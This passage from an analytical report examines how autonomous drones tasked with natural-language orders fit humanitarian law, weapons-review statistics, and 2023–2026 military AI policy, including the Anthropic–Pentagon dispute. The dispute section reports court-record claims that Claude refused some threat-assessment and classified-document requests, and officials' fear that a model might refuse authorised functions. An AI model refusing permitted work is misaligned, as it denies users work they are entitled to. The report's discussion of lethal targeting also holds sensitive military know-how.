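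| Characterize the target in law | Commander, who needs a reason to think this lorry is military | Commander for the class, but ambulances and cash vans are unsettled | Machine, unless a person names the types of target |
| Confirm the particular object | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Order 1 leaves the machine less to decide than the other orders do, but it depends heavily on what the commander knows. A lorry is ordinarily civilian, so she needs evidence about this one, such as a report that soldiers loaded it with shells. The machine then has to find the same lorry, and a matching colour is weak evidence that it has done so.

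Sari examines two existing weapons. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives on a match. People have decided beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon recognises each one by the emission that defines the category. The SPICE-250 guided bomb can recognise types of target from learned visual features. These features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the machine's contribution is harder to check.

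A drone given order 2 has the same difficulty as the SPICE-250, and there may also be no prepared profile for the phrase in the order. In both of Sari's examples, people finish the legal characterization before launch, whereas order 3 leaves it to the machine.

The question of proportionality also has to wait. An attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. With order 3, the commander can't make that comparison until somebody or something has chosen between a lorry on an empty road and a ferry with passengers. Sari gives three ways to handle this after launch:

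1. The drone sends its information to a person, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack.
2. The machine makes the assessment, which Sari thinks is beyond current systems.
3. The drone breaks off whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property. This is the least demanding technically, but a drone with order 2 would have to ignore a tank parked beside a house.

### Must people make the legal assessment before activation?

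The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. An autonomous weapon acts without human intervention after activation, so the ICRC concludes that people must make the assessment beforehand. At activation, the commander has to be sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation.

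Six days before the experts' last session, Sari set out three objections in a shorter article, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026):

- The ICRC lets machines do technical tasks but reserves legal decisions for people. A weapon that gathers sensor data and tests them against a required level of confidence is already performing parts of the legal duty to verify.
- The duty concerns a particular object. At activation, the weapon hasn't selected one, so the commander has nothing to verify.
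- The ICRC itself says that attackers should keep gathering and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack starts at activation, something must do this afterwards, and in a weapon that selects its own targets that something is the machine.

Sari adds that the ICRC's position, taken to its logical end, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept.

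The second objection seems too strong. The ICRC requires the commander to make sure that anything that could trigger a strike would be a lawful target. It doesn't require her to classify an object that the weapon hasn't found yet. If she knows that every radar transmitting in an area belongs to enemy air defences, she knows that about whichever one the Harpy finds. The objection is stronger if a civilian radar might start transmitting an hour later. The ICRC would then want tighter limits or want her to choose another weapon.

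The ICRC also has a partial answer to the third objection. It wants people to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, so a person could do some of the checking during the attack. This would not work for a drone that has lost its link, unless the drone stops attacking when that happens.

Sari's first objection is stronger, because technical and legal tasks do overlap. But a commander can still separate applying a description from choosing one. With order 2, she has decided that armoured vehicles are lawful targets and the machine looks for them, whereas with order 3 the machine decides that ferries should count as targets. The ICRC has good reason to want a person to choose the description, since a court can ask that person to justify the choice.

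Another argument for the ICRC's position comes from the wording of the law. Damian Copeland, whose 2025 book on legal reviews of autonomous weapons Sari cites, says that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" clearly refer to human thought. A state could therefore insist that people carry out or directly control those functions. Sari replies that a machine that holds fire below a set level of confidence gives effect to the rule on doubt. That is reasonable if the machine's confidence scores are reliable, but a model can misidentify an ambulance with high confidence.

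The UN drafts don't settle the dispute. They call for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean a person must perform the whole assessment or only take responsibility for it. Sari supports the second reading. He would even allow a machine to perform all four parts of verification, if it could do so to the required standard and the military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian harm.

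On that view, a sufficiently capable machine could lawfully carry out order 3 by itself. No experiment with current models comes close to showing such capability. Sari also says that people must do the verification wherever this is feasible and they would, other things being equal, do it better. Order 3 lasts all night, so a commander usually has time to approve a list of target types. For now, both views therefore lead to much the same practice for this order.

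### A worked review of order 2

Suppose that an armed force wants approval for drones that can carry out order 2: "Attack any armoured vehicle inside this area before noon." A reviewer could start with these questions:

| Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| What else does "armoured vehicle" match? | Separate results for armoured ambulances, police carriers, cash vans, buses and tractors |
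| Does the wording matter? | The same pictures with "tank", "armoured car" and "armour" |
| Does recognition hold up in poor conditions? | Results at dawn, in smoke, through a thermal camera and from the drone's usual height |
| Does the drone respect the boundary and the deadline? | Flights with jammed GPS, and an attack run that would end just after noon |
| What limits the number of strikes? | A maximum in ordinary code, because the order doesn't give one |
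| What if a crew surrenders? | Trials in which people leave the vehicle with their hands up |
| Which software did the testers use? | The exact model, threshold and standing instructions |

The first question needs statistics. Suppose that each trial shows the drone one object that it shouldn't attack, and that it wrongly accepts a share $p$ of such objects. The chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, the reviewer sets that chance to 0.05:

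$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 trials, $p$ is about 0.0099, so zero failures supports the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the reviewer decides beforehand to allow one failure, the same conclusion requires 473 trials, and allowing two failures requires 628.

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent may still be much too high. In the earlier made-up example, the drones detected 18 of the 20 armoured vehicles among 10,000 objects. At that rate, they would also mistake about 100 of the other objects for armoured vehicles, so only about 15 per cent of detections would be correct.

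Sari's survey of national manuals helps show how demanding the standard should be. Norway permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Neither France nor Spain gives a percentage, so the second row of this table uses 95 per cent as an illustration. It assumes that the detector is the only evidence about each object.

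| Standard | False detections allowed beside 18 correct ones | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Fewer than 18 | 0.18 per cent | About 1,660 |
| 95 per cent certain | About 1 | 0.0095 per cent | About 31,600 |

The armed force could reduce the number of trials needed by closing the area to traffic. If only 100 other objects remained, a failure rate of 1 per cent would produce about one false detection beside the 18 correct ones, so about 95 per cent of detections would be correct. Three hundred trials without a failure would be enough to support that figure. Requiring an operator to approve each target would also help, if the operator rejected most of the false detections.

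These calculations assume independent trials. Suppose that testers film ten ambulances 30 times each and that results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 trials then provide roughly as much information as 19 independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{300}{1+(30-1)\times0.5}\approx19$$

Even with no failures, the results support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask how many different vehicles the testers used, as well as how many pictures they took.

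The result also applies only to wordings and conditions like those in the test. Three hundred trials with "armoured vehicle" provide little evidence about how the system handles "armour". If testers divide the 300 trials equally among ten wordings, 30 trials without a failure for one wording support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Tests in clear daylight also provide little evidence about how the system performs in smoke.

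Repeated attempts can also mislead. If engineers adjust a model after each failed test but its true failure rate stays at 1 per cent, the model still has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten tests of 300 trials each. The developer should disclose every attempt, and the reviewer should keep some test pictures that the engineers have never seen.

If the evidence is sound, the reviewer could approve the phrase "armoured vehicle" for use with a fixed version of the model, up to a maximum number of strikes, in areas closed to civilian traffic. Elsewhere, the reviewer could require a person to approve each target. The approval wouldn't cover any other phrase an operator might type.

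It also wouldn't make every use of the phrase lawful. The ICRC says that sending a weapon to attack enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes would be an indiscriminate attack. It says the attack would also be indiscriminate if the commander didn't know what other objects could trigger the weapon. By that standard, a commander who types a phrase nobody has tested may break the law even if the drone happens to hit only tanks.

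## Policy documents on generative models in military systems, 2023 to 2026

A commander unsure whether she may use an untested phrase to task an autonomous system will probably consult her own armed force's rules before a treaty. Since 2023, governments, alliances and AI companies have issued many documents that might help her. But some do not mention generative models (models that produce text, images or commands), some cover only office work and planning, and many are not binding.

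### The American approval procedure

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires three officials to approve such a weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officials review it again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive weapons that a person supervises.

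The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive doesn't cover science and technology work. Early research on a language model for an armed drone would therefore probably not need a senior review.

A drone built to carry out order 3 (stopping the resupply) without further approval would need both reviews. One built for order 1 (the blue lorry) might need neither, because it appears to be semi-autonomous. But the same drone could accept both orders, and the exemption depends partly on how the department intends to use it. The department could therefore skip the reviews by describing the drone as a tool for hunting individual vehicles, even though the software would not stop an operator from typing order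 3.

A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if, among other things, its algorithms, missions or intended targets differ substantially from those already approved. That could include a variant whose operator changes the target in an order from "armoured vehicle" to "lorry with an aerial". But the officials who wrote this rule were thinking of engineers who change a weapon over months, and the three senior officials who conduct the review can't meet each time an operator rewords an order.

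In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. As of late November, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach.

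The memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". An orchestrator could fully meet that standard and still sink the ferry, because order 3 states an objective but does not specify targets. The definition of "controllability" is more useful here because it includes the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

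Other changes affect the speed and visibility of approvals. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces a provision requiring notification of waivers of the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved further rules in July. These would bind the Pentagon only if they became law.

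Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also shortened reviews of weapons used against drones. Under his memo of 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the required information. A service that has already checked a system's safety for one use case can't check it again for that use unless a material change has added a risk. Ten days may be enough to read test results if someone has already run the thousands of trials that an order like "any armoured vehicle" could require. If a counter-drone weapon took typed orders, the memo's effect would depend on whether a new phrase counted as a new use case.

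### Programmes for generative AI

In August 2023 the Pentagon created Task Force Lima to study where the department could use generative AI and what could go wrong. The task force collected more than 180 possible uses but had no power to approve weapons. In December 2024 the department replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had about $100 million for pilot projects. Most of the pilots were to cover planning, logistics, intelligence and office work, but the list also included "uncrewed and autonomous systems". The department's digital and AI office also published a non-binding toolkit that month for managing the risks of generative AI.

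President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, came with a binding framework for agencies. It barred them from removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it required testing and oversight by trained staff before they could rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties from a strike. It left autonomous weapons mainly to Directive 3000.09.

The June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The administration promised a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the replacement rules may be secret. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses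 the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closest to connecting language models to weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), it aims for an "AI-first" force "from front to back". One of its projects would develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The strategy also calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a supplier's models, and for new models to reach users within about a month of public release. Updating a drone's model that often could mean repeating the tests of every approved phrase several times a year.

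In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks, and it has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its internal platform, GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. None of this puts a model in a weapon, but staff who draft a plan on such a platform could influence what a weapon attacks.

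The most specific rules on generative AI cover software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used.

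The instruction seems to require human review when a programmer asks a model to write a new targeting routine. Its main safeguards apply before code enters a codebase. If a commander gives order 3 and the orchestrator generates a command to strike lorries, the effect on the drone may be the same, but the command never enters a codebase, so those safeguards probably don't apply.

### Rules on paper and in practice

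The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The tools they were building included some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ, which covered the report of 14 October:

- Six officials had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI.
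- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment.

Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but some were at an early stage, and ten are too few to estimate rates for the other 290. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a 2021 memo, not a department instruction. Advice on generative AI has the same weakness, since a project team can disregard it without breaking a rule.

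In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved, but did not publish, a revision of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how commanders choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

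Both can be true, because the chapter describes a possible future and the official described the present. But "human monitoring" resembles the veto design, in which a drone strikes if the operator does nothing.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's JSP 936, published in November 2024, is one of the broadest binding documents, though it is an internal order to the ministry's staff and not a statute. It applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, including AI in weapons, and requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI ethics. A British team with a drone like the one in the sample orders would have to assess its risks and name people responsible for it, whatever kind of model the drone used. These requirements therefore cover language models without a separate rule, but the team would have to work out how a new phrase in an order affects an earlier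 assessment.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly because of generative AI, which its 2021 strategy hadn't addressed. The allies repeated their principles of responsible use, such as lawfulness, reliability and traceability. These are political commitments, and each ally still decides for itself which weapons to approve.

China's published positions on weapons are older. In a 2022 working paper for the UN weapons talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are at once lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone given order 3 would fall outside this category if it had a working recall button, because a person could stop it. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public, not models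 used inside the armed forces. Neither text restricts what such a model may be told to attack. China may have unpublished internal military rules.

### Declarations by groups of states

The conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. At the third conference, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the resulting text. The United States and China did not, although both had endorsed the first one. All three texts are voluntary and apply to military AI as a whole. They can therefore cover an orchestrator as well as a missile, but they are too general to determine what instructions an operator may type.

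The UN General Assembly has dealt with autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate, non-binding resolutions. In December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked states for their views on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". A follow-up in 2025 called for informal talks in Geneva. Separate resolutions help diplomats avoid holding the same debate twice, but order 3 involves both subjects. The software that writes the list of targets looks like planning, which belongs in the debate on other military AI, while the drone that hits the ferry belongs in the debate on autonomous weapons.

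The table gives each document's position as of late November 2026.

| Document | Names generative or foundation models? | Reaches weapons? | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, though it mentions AI | Yes | Yes, on the department | Public text unchanged; ordered update overdue or unpublished |
| Task Force Lima (2023) | Yes | Not as a regulator | No | Closed in December 2024 |
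| AI Rapid Capabilities Cell (2024) | Yes | Yes, through pilots | No | Initial funding covered fiscal years 2024 and 2025 |
| Generative AI toolkit (2024) | Yes | No specific weapons rules | No | Advice; current standing unclear |
| US memorandum and framework (October 2024) | Yes, "frontier" models | In part | Yes, on agencies | Memorandum rescinded; framework presumably too |
| US AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes | Yes, to speed adoption | Yes, as orders within the department | Current |
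| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes, "frontier models" | Yes, by ordering the directive's update | Yes, on agencies | In force |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Unclear | Yes | Guides commanders | Approved but unpublished |
| US software instruction (2026) | Yes | Only through the writing of software | Yes, on the department | In force since 8 September |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Applies to AI generally | Yes | Yes, on the ministry | Current |
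| NATO AI strategy (2024) | Yes | Through general principles | No | Current |
| China's working paper (2022) | No | Yes | No | A negotiating position |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | No | Yes, on public services | In force |
| REAIM texts (2023, 2024 and 2026) | Apply to AI generally | Yes, in general terms | No | Voluntary; 2026 text has fewer supporters |
| UN resolutions on military AI (2024 and 2025) | Apply to AI generally | Leave autonomous weapons mainly to separate talks | No | Discussion continues |

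The gap between rules on weapons and rules on generative AI is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because American strategies and pilot programmes connect the two. But the binding safeguards mostly treat them separately. Directive 3000.09 controls weapons but does not discuss language models, and the software instruction controls generative AI without discussing how an operator tasks a weapon.

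### What the companies permit

Companies can restrict uses that governments allow, through their usage policies and contracts. The four best-known American suppliers have all changed their positions or their terms for military customers:

- **OpenAI** banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. Its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon permits all lawful purposes. However, the department may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.
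- **Google** promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. A year later it left the Pentagon's orchestrator contest after an ethics review, but it still joined the May agreements on classified networks.
- **xAI** forbids help with weapons of mass destruction in its public policy, which has no general ban on conventional weapons. It accepted the Pentagon's standard of all lawful uses.
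- **Anthropic** restricts weapons work in its public policy but gave the government broader terms. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

OpenAI's restriction depends heavily on the Pentagon's rules. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. If senior officials approved a drone for order 3, the contract might allow OpenAI's model to direct it. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force when the two sides signed, so a looser directive shouldn't weaken the restriction. The company also limited the agreement to models that run in the cloud, which makes it harder to put one inside a drone. That limit doesn't cover an open model on a contractor's computer, and one person told Bloomberg that OpenAI would supply such a model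 for the orchestrator contest.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to the company's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract that July. In September the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and talks on adding Claude to GenAI.mil ended without agreement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

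Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Pentagon officials answered that commanders have to know a model will perform a lawful task when they need it. According to the opinion site PJ Media, in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), they objected that Anthropic's openly stated limits created uncertainty. They didn't accuse the company of secretly sabotaging Claude. PJ Media also says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments and classified documents.

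In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors then had to certify that they weren't using its models in military work. Other federal agencies could still use Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts, as the two statutes required, and the results so far conflict.

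In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The statute behind it defines that risk as the possibility that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech.

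On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the company's motives didn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse functions the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

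Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. No decision on the request had been reported by then, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands.

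The courts haven't decided whether language models are fit to choose targets. The benchmark and navigation tests support Anthropic's reliability argument, at least for orders 2 and 3 without human approval. They don't show that a supplier should have the final say. An elected government has a serious argument that its own laws and commanders should decide how it fights. A unit that relies on a model also needs to know in advance what the model will refuse.

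The disputed limit is also ambiguous. If Claude turned order 3 into "find and strike cargo lorries" and another company's software flew the drone and fired, lawyers could disagree about whether Claude had taken part in lethal autonomous warfare. A narrow reading would allow Claude to choose the type of target.

To prevent similar disputes, NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes would help weapons reviewers, who need the fielded model to be the same one the testers used. But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which gives suppliers a strong reason not to ask for limits on weapons.

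### Do technology-neutral rules already cover this?

A defender of the present rules can argue that weapons need no policy specific to language models, because Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons whatever software they use and humanitarian law applies to every attack. Developers could also avoid a rule that named language models by using a vision-language-action model, and officials would have to rewrite the rule whenever the technology changed.

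The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that are consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get more input from the operator. This suits natural-language tasking well, since a drone that found two blue lorries and asked the operator which one to attack would be complying.

This argument is strong on coverage but weaker on what officials must check, because a drone can request input only if its software detects that something is unclear, and current models often fail to do so. With order 3, the commander's intentions may not cover the ferry. Reviewers could interpret the directive as requiring tests of ambiguous orders, but its public text doesn't explicitly require them.

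Some proposals would keep the general approach but change its scope. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Officials would then review an orchestrator even if every drone it commanded were semi-autonomous.

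An update could deal with the sample orders without mentioning language models. It could require a person to approve any target description that software derives from an order, and require the software to record that description. Both rules would apply equally to a language model, a lookup table or whatever replaces them. The recording rule would resemble the existing requirement that Pentagon programmers keep a record of models and versions.
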